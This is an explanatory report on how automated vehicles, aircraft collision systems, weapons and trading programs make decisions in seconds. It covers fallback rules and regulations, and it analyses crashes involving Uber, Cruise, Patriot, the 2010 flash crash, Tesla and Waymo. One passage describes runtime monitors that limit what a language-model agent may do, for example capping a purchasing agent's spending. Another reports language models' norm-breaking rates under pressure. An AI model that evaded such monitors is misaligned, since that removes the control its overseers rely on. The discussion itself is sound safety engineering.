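The experiments on dilemmas give little support to the idea that people's quick reactions reflect something worth copying in a system that faces the same time pressure. On average, hurried people choose much as unhurried people do, and the clearest change, at 1 s before impact, looks like a mistake. Designers may need to reject even a strong and consistent tendency, such as the readiness of Miles's participants to hit pedestrians when they had a passenger.

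*ABHBench* cites a more encouraging finding that players of its video game were more likely to make morally sound choices during a countdown. But the game's writers decided which choices to time, so the timed choices may have been easier to get right.

People's reactions are also a poor guide to what language models will do. In *GAIN* (2026), people followed the stated norm 72 percent of the time without pressure and 42 to 52 percent of the time with it. An offer of personal gain raised the rate at which people broke the norm from 10.9 to 20.1 percent, but made language models less likely to break it. GPT-5 referred the decision to a human in 31 percent of cases without pressure and in 54 to 72 percent with it.

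Referring a decision to a human works only if the human has time to make it. The experiments on hurried people show what a person is likely to do when a machine hands over control. With 1 second left, the people watching the automated car steered into the larger group more often than with 2 or 3 seconds, and the drone operators followed bad advice even when they had 15 seconds to question it.

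## What should designers decide before the system has to act?

A person given control of a car one second before impact can do little, but the car's designers have months to decide what should happen in that second. Although they can't know which street the car will be on or who will be in the way, they can specify how the system will choose. If they leave part of this unspecified, the software will still act, possibly in a way nobody intended.

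### What a specification has to settle

A specification is the written statement of what a system must do. For fast decisions it has to settle seven matters:

- the trigger, meaning what the system must detect before it makes a fast decision
- the time allowed, from detection until the brakes or steering take effect
- the options the system generates, including carrying on as before
- how it ranks those options
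- when it may override a rule it normally follows, such as the rule against crossing a solid line
- the *fallback action*, which it takes when its time runs out or no option passes its checks
- when a person takes over, how much warning that person gets, and what happens if the person doesn't respond

The trigger for an emergency manoeuvre and the time allowed for planning depend on each other. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways, triggers an emergency manoeuvre when a collision risk is "imminent", meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the collision (quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*). Suppose a car using this trigger is travelling at 15 m/s when it detects an obstacle 30 m ahead. Braking at 3.75 m/s² would be enough, so there is no emergency yet. The car crosses the threshold half a second later, at 22.5 m, and then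 has 0.43 s before it must brake at its full 7 m/s². A planner that needs 0.6 s is fast enough if it starts on detection but too slow if it waits for the trigger. Designers who set the trigger and the planning time separately could easily miss this.

EU countries approve driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It requires manufacturers to describe the conditions the vehicle is built for, how it behaves in an emergency, its fallback strategy, and what makes it call a human operator. The regulation's form has no separate entry for how long a decision may take or how the system ranks its options.

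### A policy computed before take-off

A *policy* assigns an action to every situation. If designers can list the situations, a computer can work out the best action for each one beforehand, and the system only has to look it up. ACAS X works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed it to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system airliners have carried for decades. ACAS X describes an encounter by a few quantities, such as the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's climb rates and the time until they pass. Its designers gave a near-collision a large penalty and each alert a small one, because needless alerts disrupt traffic and teach pilots to ignore them. The computer then works backwards from the moment of passing to find the best action for each situation.

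A toy example with invented numbers shows the method. If two aircraft are level (at the same altitude) when they pass, the loss is 100, and each alert adds 5. Level aircraft will still be level a second later with probability 0.5 if nobody acts and 0.1 after an alert. Aircraft at different altitudes become level with probability 0.04.

1. One second before passing, with the aircraft level, silence has an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and an alert 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. The table entry is "alert", with a loss of 15.
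2. One second before passing, at different altitudes, silence has an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4. An alert alone adds 5, so the entry is "silence", with a loss of 4.
3. Two seconds before passing, with the aircraft level, silence has an expected loss of 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 4 = 9.5. An alert has 5 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 4 = 10.1, so the entry is "silence".

The last entry is surprising because waiting is better even though the aircraft are on course to collide. Half the time they will separate unaided, and there is still a second left to act.

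ACAS X does the slow computation before take-off. In flight, it estimates about once a second which situations the aircraft might be in, averages the stored scores over them, and issues the advisory with the best average. Storing the scores takes a lot of memory. The table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, took up about 2 gigabytes. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space, but somebody then has to check that the networks give the same advice.

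The table is only as good as its model of the encounter, including the pilot's behaviour. Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, note that pilots rarely carry out a recommended manoeuvre exactly, because they also go by their instruments and what they see. They count unrealistic assumptions about pilots among the weaknesses of TCAS. In the toy version, suppose pilots ignore half of all alerts. The probability of staying level after an alert then rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Two seconds before passing, the expected loss is now 19.5 for staying silent and 18.3 for alerting, so the correct entry changes to "alert", but an aircraft with the old table would still wait.

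Such a table also returns advice for situations that its designers left out. If an intruder moves in a way the model treats as impossible, the software still finds the nearest entries and returns their advice, with no sign that anything is wrong. Designers can add a separate check for this, but they have to decide what the aircraft should do when a situation fails the check.

### A following distance with a guarantee

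Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye took a different approach in 2017. Their *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) defines how much room a car must keep, so that in an emergency it has only to compare a distance with a number. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that, it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most.

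Let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s². During its response time the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 m and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 46.225 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore

10 + 0.375 + 46.225 − 25 = 31.6 m.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond within half a second by braking at 5 m/s² or harder. RSS also has similar distances for cars side by side, and rules for right of way and limited visibility. A car must also evade a collision if it can do so without causing another. If everyone obeyed these rules within the assumed limits, nobody would collide. If only one car obeys them, others may still hit it, but it will not be to blame under RSS's definition.

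The guarantee requires no list of outcomes and no probabilities. It holds however the front car behaves, provided that car never slows faster than B. But if the front car hits a parked lorry and stops dead, the last term of the formula drops out and the safe distance becomes 56.6 m. A car following at 31.6 m that uses its full response time, accelerates during it as the formula allows, and then brakes at 5 m/s² will hit the wreck at 15.8 m/s.

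Designers could set B high enough to cover that case, but the longer gap would reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 m long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,970 cars an hour if they keep 31.6 m apart. If designers assume that front cars brake at no more than 5 m/s², the distance falls to 16.6 m and the lane carries about 3,330. Long gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions such a model needs about other road users but does not prescribe their values. A company or regulator has to choose those values, which determine which emergencies the guarantee doesn't cover.

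### Ranked rules and shared risks

RSS helps less when every available option breaks some rule. Andrea Censi and colleagues, then at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed *rulebooks* for such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule has a score for how badly a course of events violates it, with zero for no violation. Designers rank the rules by priority. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

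Suppose a branch has fallen across the lane and a pedestrian is walking along the edge of the road. The scores are invented, and the rules are listed in order of priority from left to right.

| Option | Keep 1 m from people (shortfall) | Hit nothing (impact speed) | Stay on own side (distance over the line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 m | 3 m/s | 0 m |
| Swerve left | 0 m | 0 m/s | 1.2 m |
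| Swerve right | 0.05 m | 0 m/s | 0 m |

The car swerves left. This breaks the rule about staying on its own side of the road, but the car doesn't need to deliberate because the ranking already determines which rule gives way. If an oncoming vehicle rules out swerving left, the car brakes and hits the branch, because the alternative is to pass the pedestrian at 95 cm instead of a metre. It would do this even if it hit the branch at 13 m/s. Under a strict ranking, the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any amount of damage counted under lower rules. Designers can fix this by scoring the first rule as zero until the clearance drops below, say, 80 cm, but only if they anticipate the case.

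Designers may also leave two rules unranked. If "hit nothing" and "stay on own side" were unranked, the rulebook would not determine whether to brake or swerve left, and the planner would need some other way to decide. Censi and colleagues allow this so that a regulator can later add rankings or low-priority rules to suit local law or custom, without changing the preferences already set.

Applying a rulebook can be fast, because the planner need not search through all possible behaviour as Kasenberg's prototype did. If it has already produced 500 candidate paths and applies 20 rules, it needs only 10,000 scores. Predicting what each path would lead to is slower and can go wrong, but the planner has to do it because the rules score events, not intentions. A general rule such as "hit nothing" covers a sofa on the road even if no designer thought of sofas, provided the sensors detect it. But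 harm that no rule covers scores zero, so the planner would not penalise a path for blocking an ambulance unless a rule covered it.

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), score risks instead of violations. For each candidate path, their planner estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. The planner then combines five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, account for who is responsible for the danger, and limit the risk the vehicle may impose. They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

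The principles can conflict. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist closely or widely while another car approaches. Passing closely causes 6 cyclist deaths and 1 death in oncoming cars per billion manoeuvres, and passing widely causes 4 of each (again, invented figures). The close pass has the lower total, 7 against 8, but the wide pass is better for the worst-off party and shares the risk equally. If the planner adds w times the difference between the two parties' risks to the total, the close pass scores 7 + 5w and the wide pass scores 8, so the car passes widely if w is above 0.2. A maximum of 5 deaths per billion for any one party would rule out the close pass whatever the weight. But when a child runs into the road, every path may exceed the maximum, and designers have to specify what the car does then.

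This planner needs much more information than a rulebook does, because it must estimate the probability and severity of harm to every road user on every path. The calculation leaves out anyone the sensors miss, so a path that endangers an undetected cyclist may look like the fairest one available.

### A simple controller in reserve

All of these designs are meant to make the main decision a good one. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to keep a system safe when that decision is bad. His *Simplex* architecture has a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple one that engineers can analyse fully, and a monitor. The monitor allows any action by the complex controller until the system is about to reach a state from which the simple one could no longer keep it safe, then switches control to the simple one.

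In the braking car, the simple controller might do nothing except brake at 7 m/s². Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond. The car covers up to 4.5 m before the brakes take effect and another 16.1 m while stopping, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller when the obstacle is 20.6 m away. The complex planner has 0.63 s from detection to find something better than braking. If its software crashes, or it finds nothing or produces nonsense, the car still brakes in time.

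A monitor works even when nobody can list what the complex controller might do. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes systems that execute a policy fixed in advance from systems that generate one as they run. ACAS X executes its table, whereas an agent built on a large language model generates a course of action from a goal stated in ordinary words, and its designers never listed everything it might do. As Foster notes, they still control which actions and permissions it has, and a monitor can act on those. For example, it can stop a purchasing agent from spending more than a set sum, even if nobody predicted why the agent might try.

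A Simplex design protects against unlisted faults in the planner much better than against unlisted facts about the world, because its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the car and its surroundings. Braking isn't a safe backup when a lorry is close behind, and if both controllers use the same sensors, neither will react to an obstacle that the sensors miss. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to be a flight path. A more cautious monitor also leaves the planner less time. If engineers allow 0.5 s for the brakes instead of 0.2 s, the monitor must switch at 25.1 m, and the planner has only 0.33 s.

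### Should designers decide in advance whom to hit?

Ranking rules and weighing risks both raise the older question of whether designers may decide in advance who will be harmed when a car can't avoid harming someone. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry issued 20 rules that partly rejected this. It put human life above animals and property. It held that nobody can standardise a true dilemma between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. It prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and offsetting victims against one another. But it thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

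The last two positions look inconsistent, since a car that steers towards one person to spare five seems to offset victims against one another. The commission argued that such programming can reduce everyone's risk equally if it is in place before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose one person stands on the left and five on the right, and each of the six was equally likely to be in any of the places. A rule that spares the larger group gives each person a one-in-six chance of dying, while the opposite rule gives five in six, so all six would choose the first rule beforehand. But in real traffic, people are not equally likely to be in each place. Cyclists mostly ride alone and bus passengers travel in groups, so a rule that favours larger groups moves risk from bus passengers to cyclists, who have no reason to agree to it.

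Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, and the European Commission's 2022 regulation also contains it. The EU regulation also bars ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of its occupants. It does not cover the number of people at risk, so it leaves open whether a car may hit one person to spare five. It also calls for manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account. A planner can do this by treating a pedestrian as more fragile than someone in a car. Old people are also more fragile than young ones, so a planner that used age to estimate harm would predict injuries more accurately, but it would seem to break the rule on personal characteristics.

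A self-driving car can't always prevent an accident, although many engineers think the trolley debate is beside the point because the car should in theory never get into a situation where it can't. David Twohig, who has worked for the self-driving company Waymo, calls the trolley choice a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). But with brakes that respond in 0.3 s and slow the car at 7 m/s², a car that must always be able to stop for someone stepping out 5 m ahead can't drive faster than about 23 km/h past a row of parked vehicles. Regulators don't expect a car to avoid every crash. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that UN Regulation 157 uses two models of how a driver reacts in an emergency to separate crashes the system must avoid from those it can only make less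 severe.

Philosophers have argued more carefully for scepticism about trolley cases. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the cases set aside questions of responsibility that matter on a real road and stipulate what will happen, whereas a car deals in probabilities. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that trolley cases are unusual because the car must be unable to avoid a collision but still have enough control to choose the victim. A car with time to choose between two people usually has time to brake. Geoff Keeling replied in 2020 that rarity is no objection, because we hold everything else fixed in a thought experiment to find out which considerations matter, and those considerations also apply to ordinary driving.

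Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues gave what seems the better reply in 2019, when they described a *statistical* trolley problem. A small difference in how a fleet drives changes who dies over millions of trips, even though no single car has to choose a victim. If a fleet makes a billion of the overtaking manoeuvres described above each year, its designers choose whether 6 cyclists and 1 motorist die that year, or 4 of each. They make that choice when they set the car's position in the lane, even if they never discuss it.

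The sceptics are probably right about the last second before a crash. Sensors and predictions are least reliable then, and a rule to brake in lane is easy to test and easy for other people to anticipate. That rule is also a choice made in advance, and it will occasionally kill more people than swerving would have. The case for explicit ethical decisions is stronger for speed, clearance and lane position, where designers have data and the effects are large. Designers can't settle these decisions by opinion poll. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected some 40 million answers to crash dilemmas and found a strong preference for sparing the young, which the German commission forbids.

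### What current rules require when a system cannot continue

The law covers stopping in more detail than swerving. Under the European Commission's regulation, a driverless vehicle that leaves the conditions it was built for, or suffers a failure that prevents it from driving, must carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which ends in the *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The vehicle must aim to slow at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder after a severe failure. It must not set off again until its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

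The gentle manoeuvre is different from emergency braking, for which the regulation has separate requirements. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 28.1 m to stop. If it used the gentle manoeuvre for an obstacle 30 m ahead, it would have to start braking within an eighth of a second. A specification therefore needs at least two fallback actions, one for when the system can no longer drive and another for when it has run out of time to decide.

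Triggers also need exceptions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a self-parking car to go straight to the minimal risk condition when it detects damage or misuse. But if a positioning error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, it may carry on once it detects that it is still inside.

Handing control to a person takes far longer than an emergency allows. UN Regulation 157 applies to cars whose driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised its original speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021). If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally after at least 10 s. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 m in that time and another 163 m while it stops at 4 m/s², so it has to drive safely for more than half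 a kilometre after the request. For this reason the regulation requires the active system to manage every situation itself, including failures (text on MarkLines, an automotive data site). A handover suits predictable events, such as the end of the motorway, but not split-second decisions. Driver-assistance systems, which come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), avoid the handover problem only because the driver remains responsible throughout.

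On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles, in two parallel texts. Global Technical Regulation 26 has no direct force. Each country that is party to the underlying agreement follows its own process to decide whether to adopt all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the United States almost certainly won't. China is writing more detailed mandatory standards based on the regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). UN Regulation 185, the companion text for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. The official notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object, although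 Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) had expected the regulation to take effect in about a month. If more than a fifth of the governments object by late January 2027, the regulation fails.

The new rules require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, but they set almost no numerical limits. In the draft that Sidley summarised, a vehicle must not cause a collision and must aim to make an unavoidable one less severe, but no threshold defines success. The manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough, in a document called a safety case. The company therefore decides most of the seven matters in a specification.

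The handover rules distinguish systems that rely on a *fallback user*, a person who must take over on request, from those that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is absent or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to what the UN texts now call a *mitigated* risk condition.

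How it should do so is largely open. Under proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules determine when a vehicle must reach that condition, but not the route to it or exactly how it ends. The guidance expects a full stop with the parking brake on, and its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the hard shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop and that manufacturers need not report a stop in one.

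Those examples carry different risks. A car braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² can stop in its lane in 9 s, but it is then a stationary obstacle in fast traffic. Reaching an exit might take two minutes, during which a car with a faulty sensor travels several kilometres among other vehicles. The better choice depends on which part has failed, how heavy the traffic is and whether there is a shoulder. Engineers can work through those combinations in advance and store the answers, as ACAS X stores its advisories. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so for the next few years each manufacturer will largely make this choice for itself.

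## How have automatic decisions made in seconds gone wrong?

Machines that act in seconds usually record what they sense and do, so investigators can often work out which step of the decision procedure failed. They have done this for a missile launch, a market crash and two well-known collisions involving automated cars. There is much less public evidence about two sets of incidents that came to light in 2026.

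### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car at about 20 m/s (44 mph), with an operator in the driver's seat. The table gives the sequence of events from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

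| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
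| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from what objects of that class usually do. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using the past positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so after each change it failed to recognize that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

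When Uber's software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 s before impact, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. With 0.2 s left, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because it was programmed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. The car hit Herzberg at 17.4 m/s.

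The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Within the decision procedure, the 4.4 s lost to misclassification probably mattered more than the one-second delay. The software capped braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could increase, so full braking took 1.4 s to reach. Within those limits, braking 1.2 s before impact, when the car was about 22 m away, would have lowered the impact speed only to about 15.5 m/s. At 2.5 s before impact, the car was about 47 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m if the brakes had responded without a lag.

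Volvo, which built the car, had also fitted a simpler backup, automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought that the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 4.5 m/s. In terms of Sha's Simplex design, Uber had replaced the simple controller with a person.

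After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions and to brake hard even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision. It also made Volvo's system available again. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than 4 s before impact. That is encouraging, although the engineers already knew what the object was.

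### A car that stopped and then drove on

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 6 m. The times below start from the moment the taxi hit her and come from an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise commissioned and made public (Cruise, 2024).

- At −2.9 s, a Nissan with a human driver hit her in the next lane.
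- At −0.78 s, she landed in the taxi's lane, 6.6 m from where it would hit her. This was the last moment at which braking could have prevented the collision.
- At −0.25 s, the software ordered the car to brake and steer.
- At 0 s, the taxi hit her at 8.3 m/s, and a front wheel then ran over her.
- At 1.78 s, the taxi stopped.
- At 1.83 s, it set off again to pull over, with her underneath.
- At 5.8 s, a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered another stop, which it completed at 8.8 s.

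The software had to choose between two fallback actions. It would make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision, but pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. Just before impact, the taxi's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. If the software had identified either the collision type or the lane correctly, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

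Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking what had happened. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical of the taxi's behaviour before the impact. The taxi more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 s that the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for what would happen to her if the Nissan hit her.

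The decision to pull over was less excusable than the late braking because it had no deadline. The taxi had stopped on a street with a 25 mph limit, and waiting a few seconds would probably have added little risk. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 s of the impact, when the taxi was already moving again. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed their permission to move. He also points out that a "minimal risk condition", the stopped state the taxi was trying to reach, is not necessarily the least risky option. Cruise later updated the software and issued a recall.

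### A friendly aircraft that fitted a missile's description

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system whose computer classifies targets automatically. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

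As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

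*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The fault therefore lay largely in the rules. The criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on those Iraq was thought to have, so a descending jet could match them more easily. The rules also counted a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

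False alarms were also likely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had recognised every missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have raised nine correct alarms and about four false ones, nearly a third of the total. The board thought that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

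More human control does not help if everyone relies on the same mistaken information. In April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a *Washington Post* report in the AI Incident Database. By contrast, the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked outside information that might have corrected the computer, because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

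### A market crash and a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the official findings of the two US market regulators. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly this filled the order.

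WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the feedback that followed. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling them. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth, a 9 percent rule raises sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute, even though no new buyers have arrived. The program's designers had assumed that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales, which was no longer true.

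At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to rise, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving people time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in that explanation, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. But the recovery began while the selling program was still running, as it did until 2:51, so the program's end did not start the recovery. The pause applied only to the futures. At about the same time, buyers also disappeared from the market in individual shares, some of which sold for a penny.

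### Stationary Teslas and closed freeways

In October 2025, other vehicles hit two Teslas that had stopped in live freeway lanes, killing both Tesla drivers. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the US safety regulator. On 6 October, a lorry hit a Model 3 in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into another lorry. On 31 October, a pickup hit a Model 3 from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

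According to filings on two fatal freeway crashes, each Tesla was at 0 mph and a driver-assistance system had verifiably been engaged. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* reports that the system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, which leaves open whether it was still in control when the car stopped. Tesla redacted the account of each crash, the software version and the field showing whether the car was within its permitted operating area, calling them confidential business information. Nobody outside the investigation can yet tell why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there or because the driver was unresponsive, or the driver may have braked. If the software stopped the cars, the crashes would illustrate the danger of a fallback that leaves a car in fast traffic.

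More is known about Waymo's trouble with construction zones. In May 2026 the company took its driverless taxis off freeways in four areas to improve how they handled such zones, SFist (2026) reported. A day earlier it had suspended all service in four other cities because of extreme weather, after some cars had driven into flooded areas. ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 had entered freeway work zones. Some had driven past signs announcing that a ramp was closed, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

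On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, published that month, reported Waymo's statement that no collisions or injuries resulted. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the state's power to impose restrictions limited to particular places, speeds or weather.

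Waymo had known about the problem for at least six months by then, so its designers' list already included construction zones. Its cars either failed to recognise the closures or gave them too little weight. A driver can usually see a closed ramp or a line of police cars well in advance, so the cars may also have had plenty of time to respond, and a faster decision procedure would not necessarily have helped.

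### When did waiting help?

Waiting, like further computation, can be judged by what it might change and what it uses up. The table lists both for the four cases with detailed timelines.

| Case | Time before acting | What might have changed the decision | What waiting used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 1 s delay | The software's second check, or the operator | About 19 of the last 22 m |
| Cruise | 0.05 s stop | Remote staff | A few seconds in a city street |
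| Patriot | Up to about 1 min | The aircraft's changing flight path | Some of the time left to stop a real missile |
| Futures market | 5 s pause | New orders from traders | Five seconds of trading |

Uber's delay used up nearly all the remaining distance. The software had not alerted the operator, who looked back at the road only about a second before impact. Braking gently during the check would have been better, since the car could have released the brakes after a false alarm. The Patriot crew and the Cruise taxi both had time to gather more information but acted without doing so. The exchange could stop all its traders at once, an advantage no car has, since the traffic behind a stopped car keeps moving.

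More time would not have been enough for software that couldn't represent what was happening. Everyone knows that people cross roads away from crossings, but Uber's designers had not built this into the software. The Cruise taxi's camera showed the pedestrian's legs the whole time she was under the car, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them or identified them as part of a person. A colleague asking obvious questions might have found these omissions before anyone was hurt, unlike the unforeseeable discoveries that trouble decision theorists.

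### What the failures leave out

Investigators study crashes, but seldom the times the same rule prevented one. Suppose Uber's software raised 10,000 alarms, only ten of them real, and braking hard for a false alarm injured someone one time in 1,000. Braking immediately for every alarm would injure about ten people. If a one-second check caught every false alarm but led to an injury in five of the ten real emergencies, the delay would halve the number of injuries. Investigators would see the five people it harmed but not the ten it spared. If needless braking injured someone only one time in 10,000, the delay would injure more people than it spared.

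Uber's concern about sudden braking was reasonable. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking. But a fear of false alarms cannot justify the rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable, because by then the software had already spent one second checking and the hazard was still there.

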